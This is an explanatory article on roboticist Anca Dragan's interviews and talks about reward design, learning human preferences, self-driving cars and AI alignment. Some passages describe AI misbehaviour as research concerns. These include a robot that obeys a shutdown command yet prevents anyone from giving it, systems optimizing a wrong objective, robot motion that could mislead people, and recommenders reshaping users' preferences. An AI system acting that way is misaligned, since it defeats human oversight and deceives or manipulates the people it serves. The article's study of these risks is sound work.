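# Anca Dragan's interviews and talks on robots, reward and AI safety

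## Dragan's career, the interviews and the terms they use

Anca Dragan is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want, which can differ a good deal from what they tell it. Dragan came to the problem through work on robot arms and self-driving cars, and now works on it for Gemini, Google's family of large language models. She explained her views in interviews and talks between 2017 and 2026. Her central question, how a machine can find out what people want from it, changed much less in that time than the machines did.

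### Career

Dragan earned her first degree in computer science at Jacobs University Bremen in Germany and her doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*. Her doctoral work was on legible motion planning, which means making a robot move so that an onlooker can quickly tell what it is about to do, according to Robotic Art's *Anca Dragan*. She joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015 and founded the InterACT Lab there to develop algorithms for robots that work with and around people. She also became a lead researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley's alignment group.

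Dragan has given slightly different accounts of when she began to worry about goals. In the abstract of her 2025 lecture *What to optimize for*, she says she formed the intuition in graduate school that "what to optimize was the deeper and harder question than how to optimize". In a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, as *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), she said that objectives had not troubled her at first because robots didn't work. Everyone knew that a robot should pick up an object without hitting anything, but it couldn't do so. She began to worry at Berkeley, around the time when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and machines were plainly getting better at pursuing whatever objective they had. The 2023 account is more specific and probably the better guide, though she may have had the idea for years before it became a research program.

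Dragan also consulted for Waymo, the driverless-car company that shares a parent with Google, while she was a professor. She says in her biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks (*Anca Dragan*), that she did this for six years and helped plan how Waymo could deploy a safety-critical system that relied more and more on learning. She advised the team that predicted what other road users would do and planned the car's response.

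Dragan announced her move to DeepMind at the start of the December 2023 talk. She said she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment because AI capabilities had grown to the point where she ought to contribute to alignment in industry as well. The job covered current and later models, and both near-term and long-term risks. In the Underline biography, she describes leading several teams whose work covers both the Gemini models already in use and more capable future ones.

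She was still writing for Google on the subject in 2026. On October 13 the company published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the safety and security of a new Gemini model. Conference Intel's *What to optimize for*, which summarizes the 2025 lecture and includes an "AI review", credits her with another role, co-leading Gemini's post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Dragan doesn't mention that role in her biography or the lecture's abstract, so her safety role is the only one she confirms herself.

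### The interviews and talks

Four long or substantial interviews and three talks carry most of what Dragan has said in public about these questions.

| Date | Form and length | Host or venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2017 | Written interview | Ariel Conn, Future of Life Institute | The Asilomar AI Principles |
| March 19, 2020 | Podcast interview, 1 h 39 min | Lex Fridman, episode 81 | Human-robot interaction and the design of rewards |
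| July 2021 | Podcast interview | Pieter Abbeel, *The Robot Brains*, episode 15 | Driving among people, objectives in plain English, changing preferences |
| December 2023 | Talk | FAR.AI Alignment Workshop | Errors in models of human behavior |
| August 28, 2024 | Podcast interview, 38 min | Hannah Fry, *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* | AI safety, from present harms to extreme risks |
| 2024 | Talk | FAR.AI Alignment Workshop | AI that competently pursues the wrong goal |
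| July 17, 2025 | Invited talk, one-hour slot | International Conference on Machine Learning | What AI systems should optimize |

None of the interviewers approached Dragan as a critic. Conn interviewed her for the institute that had organized the conference they discussed. Fridman, who hosts a popular long-form show on science and technology, introduced her as one of the most brilliant roboticists in the world to talk with. Abbeel, like Dragan, is a Berkeley professor and a faculty member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, interviewed her for Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024). Its credits end with the words "Commissioned by Google DeepMind", and its suggested reading consists of two DeepMind documents. The episode is good evidence of how Dragan and her employer want to explain their work, but if it doesn't mention Google's weak points,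 that is little evidence that Google has none.

Dragan was consulting for Waymo at the time of the 2020 conversation, a good part of which is about driving, but Fridman told listeners at the outset that she was speaking purely as a Berkeley professor. The title of Lex Fridman Podcast's *#81* (2020) includes "reward engineering", but the timed outline on the episode's page lists only about seven minutes on how people specify good rewards and another four or so on what human behavior reveals about them.

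Dragan's exact words are harder to establish than her views. Software produced the transcript of the Fridman episode in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Anca Dragan*, and its first line gives her name as "Anka Joghan". An error such as a dropped "not" would be much harder to spot. The 2017 interview is more reliable because Conn prints the answers in quotation marks, apart from one passage on sharing the gains from automation that she labels as a paraphrase. FAR.AI's transcript of the 2023 talk even includes the moment when Dragan loses her place in the slides. Its heading uses the phrase "optimized misalignment", but she never says it in that talk, and Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, a compilation of her remarks, gives that title to the separate FAR.AI talk of 2024.

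Some of her later positions appear only in writing. She and three DeepMind colleagues, including Rohin Shah, wrote *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), on preparing for AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In September 2026 she and Shah published an essay on how much of an AI model's reasoning people can still read. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, summarizes the essay. Her undated lecture *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences* covers what the makers of large pretrained models might learn from robotics.

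### The 2017 interview

The earliest of these conversations, Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), already contains most of the argument Dragan later developed. The interview arose from the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI development, known as the Asilomar Principles. Dragan told Conn that she signed them to support more careful thinking about the technology and its effect on society. But some principles that "seemed great on the surface" worried her as possible policies.

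Her reason was that laws are as hard to write as a robot's utility function, because nobody can imagine every situation in which a law will apply and be sure that it will still match what lawmakers meant. Engineers use a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is, to give a machine its goals. In the later interviews Dragan mostly speaks of a reward function instead, which means the same thing for her purpose.

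The comparison works for drafting rules but less well for applying them. A judge can consider a law's purpose when a case arises that the legislature did not foresee, whereas a machine that maximizes a formula takes the formula as given. Dragan's proposal later in the same interview partly addresses this problem. She argued that an agent (any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) should be uncertain about its objective and should treat what people tell it as "valuable observations about the true, underlying, desired objective". On this view, an instruction is evidence of what someone wants, and the agent should keep checking its understanding with the people it serves.

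The proposal stems from Dragan's complaint about how her field had defined its subject. AI researchers had always described an agent as rational if it maximizes expected utility, and had assumed that the utility was known. That requires someone to specify the utility exactly, and in Dragan's experience people can't, not even AI experts. In robotics, for example, researchers had defined how a robot should move without allowing for the people nearby, and had defined learning from demonstration as if people could demonstrate a task perfectly.

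Dragan thought the danger was that robots would optimize whatever people told them to, not that they would "try to revolt against humanity". She considered the surprising behavior that could result an immediate risk, and did not think good intentions would remove it. She did not expect mathematical proofs of safety to remove it either, because such proofs show that a system will respect certain constraints, and someone has to think of the constraints first. In her example, a sufficiently intelligent robot could follow a rule that it must always obey the command to turn off, and still find ways to stop anyone from giving the command. She concluded that designers should build safety in from the beginning rather than add it to a capable system afterward.

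Dragan said it was "very important" that AI researchers join the public debate about safety. Otherwise, she said, the conversation would be left to well-meaning people who don't know how the technology works. Buteau's compilation paraphrases this as "must", which is a fair summary of her view but not her word. She applied the same standard to herself when asked about an arms race in autonomous weapons, which she compared to cheap and easily available nuclear weapons. She said she was not qualified to judge how to prevent one and assumed that it would take international treaties.

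### Rewards and models of people

An engineer needs some mathematics to build a machine that treats what people say and do as evidence about what they want. Dragan has used the same few mathematical terms in nearly everything she has said since.

A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes, and the agent's job is to maximize its total score. A delivery robot might earn 10 points for reaching the right door, lose 1 for every minute on the way and lose 100 for hitting someone. In the traditional picture, as Dragan put it in 2023, this function "falls from the sky", and the researcher has to find the actions that score best. She prefers a picture in which the reward function is in a person's head and the agent must maximize it without ever seeing it.

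*Inverse reinforcement learning* is one way to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behavior and infers the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing. A commuter who always takes the long road by the river may value the view, or she may never have heard of the short road. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so an agent cannot infer what she wants without assuming something about how her choices relate to her wishes.

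Such an assumption, written as mathematics, is a *human model*. The standard one is *Boltzmann rationality*, or noisy rationality: people usually choose the better option, but not always, and they slip more often when the options are close in value. In symbols,

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one works out the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by their sum. The number β (beta) stands for how reliably the person picks what is best for them.

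If two options are worth 1 and 2, a person at β = 0 chooses the better one 50% of the time, because value has no influence. The person chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Only the difference between the values matters, so options worth 101 and 102 would give the same percentages.

An agent that learns from people runs this calculation backward. Suppose a household robot starts with even odds on whether its owner prefers coffee or tea, and that the preferred drink is worth 2 to the owner and the other 1. Over three mornings, the owner takes coffee twice and tea once. A robot that assumes β = 1 should now be 73% confident that the owner prefers coffee, while one that assumes β = 5 should be more than 99% confident. If the owner really chooses with β = 1, the second robot is far too confident because it assumes the wrong β. *Human model misspecification* means learning from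 people with a wrong model of how they behave.

Developers use the same formula to train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second system, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits those picks. Under the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, an answer that scores one point higher than the other should be picked in 73% of comparisons; if nine raters in ten prefer it, the gap should be about 2.2 points. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Dragan links this method to earlier work she did with Dorsa Sadigh in 2015 and 2016, in which they asked people which of two options was better and learned a reward function from the replies.

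In the 2023 talk, Dragan said that the model of humans as noisily rational can be useful but is "completely wrong". In this model, people's errors are random, so they tend to cancel out as an agent watches more choices. But if a person errs in the same direction every time, an agent using the model will mistake those errors for what the person wants.

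## Robots that share space with people: the 2020 conversation with Lex Fridman

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2020, Dragan discussed what changes when a robot has to work among people. She suggested that when people keep making the same mistake, an engineer might work out what they wrongly believe. Nearly four years later, she called the noisy-rational model "completely wrong".

Dragan defined human-robot interaction narrowly, as the study of how a task that a robot can already do alone changes when the robot does it for someone. She left out the social side, such as how a robot should hold a conversation or how tall it should be, though she noted that height affects how people treat it. The task changes partly because other people are acting in the same space. A robot that goes to the cafeteria for coffee will find people there reaching for things too. The goal also changes. A programmer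 can tell a robot to clean a house, but the person who lives there has opinions about how to clean it and how close the robot may come. Dragan thinks the robot should serve that person's preferences rather than the programmer's.

A robot must predict people's actions to move safely around the cafeteria, and infer the householder's preferences to please her. Dragan treats these as nearly the same problem, though she admits that not everyone agrees. She argues that people act to achieve something, so a robot that understands what they want can also anticipate what they will do.

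A pedestrian's position and speed are enough to predict where he will be in half a second. His goal matters more when something unusual happens, such as a van blocking his path, and Dragan's argument is based on such situations. She said that many different models of a person fit the same recorded behavior but make different predictions about situations that nobody recorded. A robot that plans its best response to one of these models can easily end up out of distribution, in a situation unlike the recorded data, where the model is useless. Engineers can rule out many of the models by assuming that people have intentions, but Dragan added that they must also be able to detect when this assumption fails.

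Some knowledge about people follows from the assumption. Fridman wondered whether engineers would have to tell a robot explicitly that people fear death. Dragan thought they might not have to, because anyone with a goal has a reason to stay alive to reach it.

### From noisy choices to false beliefs

Dragan outlined the history of these models for Fridman. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described people as choosing whatever maximizes their utility. In the late 1950s Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard allowed for noise, and roboticists later adopted that version under the name Boltzmann rationality. In the 1970s behavioral economists argued that people rely on rules of thumb and depart from rationality in many ways. This gave engineers a long list of errors but no single formula to replace the old one.

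The simple models worked for a while, but Dragan said they fail on tasks that people find hard to control, such as steering a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The person's commands look almost random, and a robot that treats them as noise learns little about where the person wants the arm to go. She said human behavior was so hard to make sense of that some days she wanted to switch jobs.

Dragan proposed giving people "the benefit of the doubt" by assuming that they act fairly rationally on beliefs that differ from the robot's. She doubted herself a little, asking what she could know that 50 years of behavioral economics had missed.

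The idea has a precise form. An agent that plans ahead can value an action with the Bellman equation:

value of an action = expected (immediate reward + discounted value of the situation it leads to)

An engineer who uses this equation to interpret a person normally assumes that the person sees the true situation and knows what each action will lead to and how rewarding the result will be. Dragan's group tried dropping these assumptions. Someone choosing a film on Netflix, for instance, may still be finding out what she likes, so her choice is weak evidence of a settled preference.

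### The lunar lander experiment

Dragan's main evidence was an experiment on people who misjudge the effects of their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags, and most people crash it.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the physics is known and infers the reward. Reddy and colleagues already knew the game's reward, which was for landing between the flags, so they looked for the physics under which a player's button presses would have been nearly optimal. The physics that fit best made the game run more slowly than the real one, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity.

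The researchers then used this imagined physics to help the player. Each time the player pressed a button, the software worked out where the craft would have gone if the player's beliefs had been true. It then fired whichever engine would bring the craft closest to that point under the real physics.

Twelve people played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it. The researchers varied which came first, so that practice would not favor either condition. Players landed successfully far more often with help (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). Differences that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments if the help did nothing. Players also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady the craft. Afterward they rated statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with these averages:

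| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Without help, players crashed nearly every time, yet they leaned toward saying that they understood the physics. That fits Dragan's idea that they were acting sensibly on a false belief. But even with help, the score for not crashing stayed below the midpoint of 4, so her summary for Fridman, "People land the damn thing", was a little generous. She also told him that the result was not conclusive.

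The help may have worked simply because it slowed the craft. It cut average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. The experiment did not test slowing the craft alone. Reddy and colleagues themselves allowed that people might know the true physics but be unable to plan with it quickly enough. Which explanation is right matters little to a player who wants to land, but it matters for the claim that the software had inferred what players believe.

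The method also needs tasks whose goal is already known. In a simulated test, the researchers gave an artificial user scrambled controls. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover the user's rewards until they supplied the user's mistaken beliefs, which they had learned separately. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs separately. A household robot would therefore have to watch its owner do tasks with known goals before it could interpret the owner's other actions.

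### Influence in both directions

Fridman asked whether a robot could learn more about a person by acting instead of only watching, and Dragan answered with an example from driving. A self-driving car needs to change lanes in front of another driver, who will make room if she is defensive but not if she is aggressive. The car could drive next to her for miles without detecting which she is, because both kinds of driver behave the same way when going straight. So it edges toward her lane and checks whether she slows down.

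Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, the work behind this example, had the car keep a probability for each type of driver and update it by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type of driver would react this way

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car starts with even odds that a driver is defensive or aggressive, and that defensive drivers slow down for an edging car 80% of the time and aggressive ones 20%. If the driver slows down, the two products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for defensive and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for aggressive, so the probability that she is defensive rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If she slows down for a second nudge, it rises to 94%. But if the car only drives alongside, both types carry on equally often, so the odds stay even.

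The software chose maneuvers by balancing how much it expected each one to reduce its uncertainty against ordinary driving aims such as avoiding collisions. In the invented example, even odds amount to one bit of uncertainty. A nudge removes 0.28 bits on average, and driving alongside removes none.

Although Dragan spoke of aggressive and defensive drivers, the experiments compared attentive and distracted ones. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The autonomous car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. It identified their state more accurately with these probes than by passive observation. Probing is most dangerous with a distracted driver, who may not react, so the software made the car retreat when the driver seemed distracted.

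Other researchers have found that knowing drivers' hidden traits is useful, though only in simulation. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, found that a planner that knew every driver's traits changed lanes on a freeway significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reported gains from probing over passive learning, again with a simulated driver who, unlike real drivers, never adapts. Sadigh and colleagues warned that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes her, and they did not test whether people would accept being probed.

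A car can also influence other drivers without trying to learn anything. Dragan said that self-driving cars get stuck when merging onto a highway partly because they predict that traffic will keep coming, find no gap and wait. If the car inched forward, someone might slow down and let it in. The same group simulated both approaches in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). A car that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle merged behind, while one that modeled the driver's response merged ahead, predicting that the driver would brake. The second plan is quicker, but its safety depends on that prediction being right.

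Dragan described such encounters as a game in which the players' interests partly overlap. Neither driver wants a crash, but both want to get home first. Fridman doubted that people nudge each other much. He said pedestrians often just step out, and drivers see their confidence and plan around them. This still influences the driver, but the pedestrian commits to crossing before learning anything about the driver.

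People also draw conclusions about robots. If a car cuts someone off, onlookers will think it is aggressive, and if a robot heads for a door, they will think it is going there. Dragan's group gave the robot a model of how people draw these conclusions. In the model, an onlooker assumes that the robot acts rationally and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The robot then chooses movements that make her as confident as possible in the correct conclusion. This extends Dragan's doctoral work on legible motion, which dealt with a robot's next move, to traits such as driving style. The same calculation could also produce movements that mislead people, if designers gave the robot that goal.

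### Is driving mainly about people?

Fridman presented Dragan with a view he attributed to Jim Keller, a chip designer who had led Tesla's Autopilot team for a time. In this view, driving is basically a ballistics problem in which the car has to avoid hitting things and can ignore that some of them are people. Fridman himself thought people made driving at least ten times harder.

Dragan agreed with Fridman. If downtown San Francisco had no pedestrians, cyclists, scooters or human drivers, she said, "I think driving at that point is done." She was assuming a car with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and conceded that changing weather might still cause trouble. Fridman worried mainly about rare failures to recognize what is on the road. He thought these were less dangerous at city speeds than at highway speeds.

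Dragan's consulting work for Waymo is relevant to her comments on self-driving cars, especially her remark that it was "kind of irresponsible" not to use LiDAR. Waymo uses LiDAR, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called a crutch. She called her remark a personal opinion and said she didn't know enough to judge systems that rely on cameras alone.

In 2020 a few companies were running driverless cars in small areas. Waymo's record since then allows a better test of both views. In September 2026 the company said its cars had been in 841 (82%) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figures cover 271 million driverless miles, and the advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

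The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 against 4.06) over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautioned that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

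These numbers show that Waymo's cars can drive among people more safely than human drivers do. But a car that gave way to everyone would also have few crashes, so Waymo's cars could be this safe without being good at interaction.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Highway 280, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred on May 18. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

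Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was its second freeway halt in California in 2026. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

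The construction closures count somewhat against Dragan, because a car has to recognize a closed lane even when no one is nearby. But her claim was about a city center, not a freeway, so the closures weaken the general idea more than what she actually said. Fridman's worry about highway speeds seems more justified in hindsight.

The traffic break counts against the ballistics view. Officers hold traffic back by driving slowly in front of it, and other drivers have to understand that they should stay behind. A car that finds a clear path around the patrol vehicles may avoid a collision, but it would still be wrong to pass them.

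### Supervising a car

Fridman then turned to cars that steer themselves while a person watches, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot or Cadillac's Super Cruise. Dragan warned against assuming that someone who would avoid an accident while driving would also avoid it while supervising. She said the car may get into situations that the person would never have got into alone and so has no practice handling. She also said that watching is different from doing, which research on airplanes had fairly well established. She compared supervisors to students, who learn to think better when they look for an answer than when a teacher gives it to them.

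Fridman accepted the research but said many of its predictions had not matched what he had seen. His team's data and his conversations with drivers gave him the impression that people supervising a fairly "dumb" system were more alert than usual. He suggested that a person and such a car might do better together than the person alone, and that nobody yet knew whether these systems were fundamentally unsafe.

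Dragan agreed that this was "really possible" but objected to designers taking it for granted. She said they should work out how the car must behave to keep the driver engaged, and aim to make the driver much better than she would be alone. That aim differs from having the driver do nothing until the car needs her.

Fridman gave no figures, and his own condition, that the system is dumb, limits the argument. If that is why people stay alert, they may pay less attention as the system improves, just when its remaining mistakes become rare and hard to anticipate. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, treats the question as open for newer cars that can explain a maneuver or prepare the driver to take over. Such a car changes the driver behavior it measures, so earlier findings about attention may not carry over. Feng proposes judging these systems by whether drivers understand them,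 rely on them to the right degree and can act in time.

Waymo has also returned to supervision on freeways, where Paoletto says it plans to continue testing with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car. The specialist has training that an ordinary car owner lacks, but still has to stay alert while the car drives.

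## Why written rewards fail, and what else shows what people want: 2020 to 2023

In the 2020 interview, Fridman asked Dragan how engineers come up with good reward functions, and she replied that "the answer is we don't". She had long thought that rewards were hard to write for robots that serve people, because each person wants something different. By 2020 she had concluded that rewards are hard to write even for a robot that works alone.

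When Dragan plans the motion of a robot arm, she writes a reward, a formula that sets how much it matters to stay away from people, to be efficient, and so on. She picks some situations that seem representative and adjusts the formula until the best-scoring behavior in them is the behavior she wants. But the robot will optimize the same formula in every later situation, including ones she never thought of. Dragan said she had been tuning such formulas for ten years and had ignored the problem for a while. Engineers no longer had to write rules for behavior, but they had moved much of that work into designing the reward, though she granted that there was far less of it there.

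Dragan was worried about behavior that is optimal under the reward formula and still unwanted, which is a different problem from a robot being bad at its task and dropping a cup. *AI agents that do what we want*, by Brown, reports that in an October 2023 lecture at Berkeley she used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because the spell didn't include when to stop pouring water. Fridman thought this was more a human problem than a robotics one, and his conversation with Dragan turned to Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops being a good one once people optimize for it. For example, a call center that rewards short calls may get operators who hang up on customers.

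### Treating a reward as evidence

Dragan's remedy is to stop treating the written reward as the definition of the task. She told Fridman that it isn't "gospel", because designers do their best but aren't perfect. In 2017 she had told Conn that an agent should treat what people tell it as evidence, and she now applied this to the reward written by the expert who programs the robot.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper Dragan co-wrote, turned the idea into a calculation. They assumed that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the situations she has in mind:

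chance of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior it produces in the training situations)

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the designer choosing among formulas instead of drinks or routes. The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

probability that a reward is the true one ∝ prior probability × chance that a designer who wanted it would write what she wrote

The second step takes a lot of computation, because to work out that chance the robot has to compare the written reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and plan its behavior under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One used only a random sample of the alternatives. In the other, the robot worked out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behavior β times.

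Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot and tests it on dirt and grass, never thinking of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in her tests, so her reward function is no evidence about what that weight should be. Say −10, 0 and +1 are equally likely, and a shortcut across one lava square saves the robot 2 points of travel. A robot that treats the missing weight as 0 values the shortcut at 2 and takes it. A robot that averages the three weights gets −3, so it values the shortcut at 2 − 3 = −1 and goes around.

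The average works here only because the bad possibility is much larger than the good one. If the weights were −10, 0 and +10, the average would be 0 and the robot would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty the robot has calculated. They had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards instead, which gives the shortcut a reward of 2 − 10 = −8. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, so it would drive around a pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold.

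They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence mostly avoided the lava. In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot that treated the reward as evidence went to the real target, where the sensors' readings matched.

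In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer based the reward directly on those measurements. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could easily mistake a lava square for the target.

The results are encouraging but narrow. The tests used a simulated designer and compared the method only with a robot that took its reward literally. A simpler robot that avoided anything it hadn't seen in training might have done as well. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are random, although a real designer may forget the same kind of thing every time.

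Two follow-ups in 2018 had designers give the robot more input. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, the robot asked the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the most informative questions. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, designers wrote a separate reward for each situation, and the robot combined them as evidence about one underlying reward. This reduced the burden on designers and improved overall performance. It also fits Dragan's complaint about tuning, because designers don't have to find a single formula that works in all the situations at once.

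### Pushes, stops and a row of shoes

Dragan said that people "leak" information about what they want. Her first example was a person who pushes a robot arm away because it has come too close. An engineer can program the arm to resist the push as a disturbance, or to go slack so the person can move it easily. Dragan's group instead treats the push as a sign that the robot's reward is wrong. If the arm was moving optimally by its own reward and the person still intervened, the person must disagree with that reward. The robot adds the force of the push to the force it was already applying, treats the combined motion as close to what the person wants, and adjusts its reward to fit.

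Fridman objected that the safety driver in a self-driving car may take over for "a million reasons". Dragan agreed that many explanations can fit one signal and that a robot might need much more data. She suggested the robot could also test the explanations. If someone pushes a robot arm that is passing between them and their laptop, they may want it to keep away from them or from the laptop. The robot could next pass near the person but far from the laptop, and see if they push again. Dragan said her group had thought about using such tests to interpret corrections but had not done it.

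Someone who hits a robot's emergency stop is telling it that stopping and staying stopped was better than what it was about to do. But people react to what they expect a robot to do, which may not be what it had planned. If a person panics over a harmless movement, a robot that takes the stop literally will learn to avoid something safe. The robot should stop in either case, but it should be less sure that the movement it had planned was bad.

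In Dragan's last example, which she called "really, really crazy", a robot enters her home and finds her shoes in a row. It never saw her line them up, but someone must have made the effort, and so presumably cares about the result.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which Dragan also co-wrote, presents a method for this. For each reward that a person, Alice, might have, the robot considers all the ways she could have acted before it arrived and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the scene it sees. It then favors the reward that makes that scene most likely. If Alice has walked around a room for some time and a fragile vase is still whole, she probably cares about the vase.

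The researchers compared this robot with one that followed only its written reward and one that also paid a penalty for any change to the scene:

| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Preferences inferred from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks it | Breaks it to keep it in one place | Avoids it |
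| Basket of apples, no written task | Acts arbitrarily | Does nothing | Picks more apples |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | Lets it run down | Fails to keep it running | Puts in a battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The last vase was so far from Alice's route that she wouldn't have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared. The robot did avoid this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reports that a deep-learning version behaved the same way in these tests.

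Dragan raised an objection to the shoe example. A messy house doesn't mean she wants a mess. If she put her effort into something else, a robot can infer only that the other thing mattered more to her, and to infer that, it needs to know how much time she had.

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the robot gets that time wrong. If it assumes that Alice had 100 steps and she picked only two apples, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples. Similarly, a household robot that overestimates its owner's free time would conclude from a mess that she doesn't care much about tidiness. Overestimating the time does less harm to inferences about what to avoid, because a vase that stays intact for longer is even stronger evidence that someone was careful. A scene is therefore more reliable evidence of what a robot shouldn't disturb than of which chores it should do.

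The tests took place in small grids where the robot already knew how the world worked and which features might matter. Shah and colleagues also noted that people want some things they never worked for, such as oxygen in the air. A robot that looks for signs of human effort won't infer that people want them.

### Asimov's laws and changing preferences

Fridman also asked about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey orders and to protect themselves. Dragan replied that the laws are in words and she would have to turn them into mathematics. An engineer would have to define harm and decide what it means to obey people who often fail to say what they want. She preferred a robot that keeps adjusting its understanding over one with fixed laws.

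She returned to the subject with Abbeel on July 7, 2021, in The Robot Brains Podcast's *Anca Dragan on why Asimov's three laws of robotics need updating* (2021). The episode description also lists how to teach a driverless car human values and why the future of robots probably won't be a science-fiction dystopia. According to Antoine Buteau's summary, Dragan objected to Asimov's laws because no fixed rule fits every case, much the same objection she had made to written laws in 2017. She illustrated this with King Midas, an example from her Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and forgot about his food and family.

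Russell had offered a replacement for Asimov's laws in his book *Human Compatible*. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes his three principles as an echo of those laws with "less naivete". Like Dragan's 2017 proposal, they call for a machine that is uncertain what people want and looks to them for guidance. Such a machine has to interpret people correctly instead of relying on someone to write a perfect rule.

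Preferences are even harder to interpret if they change. The Netflix viewer in Dragan's 2020 example may have a settled taste, which a robot could learn by watching for longer. But according to Buteau, Dragan said in 2021 that recommender systems change people's preferences through what they show them, so it isn't clear which version of a person to serve.

Suppose a viewer values a documentary at 5 and an angry political clip at 3. After a month of angry clips, she values the clips at 8 and still values documentaries at 5. Each clip is 2 points worse than a documentary by her original preferences and 3 points better by her new ones. Both sets of numbers describe her correctly at different times, so more data about her won't settle which set the system should use. Someone has to decide whether the system may change her preferences in this way.

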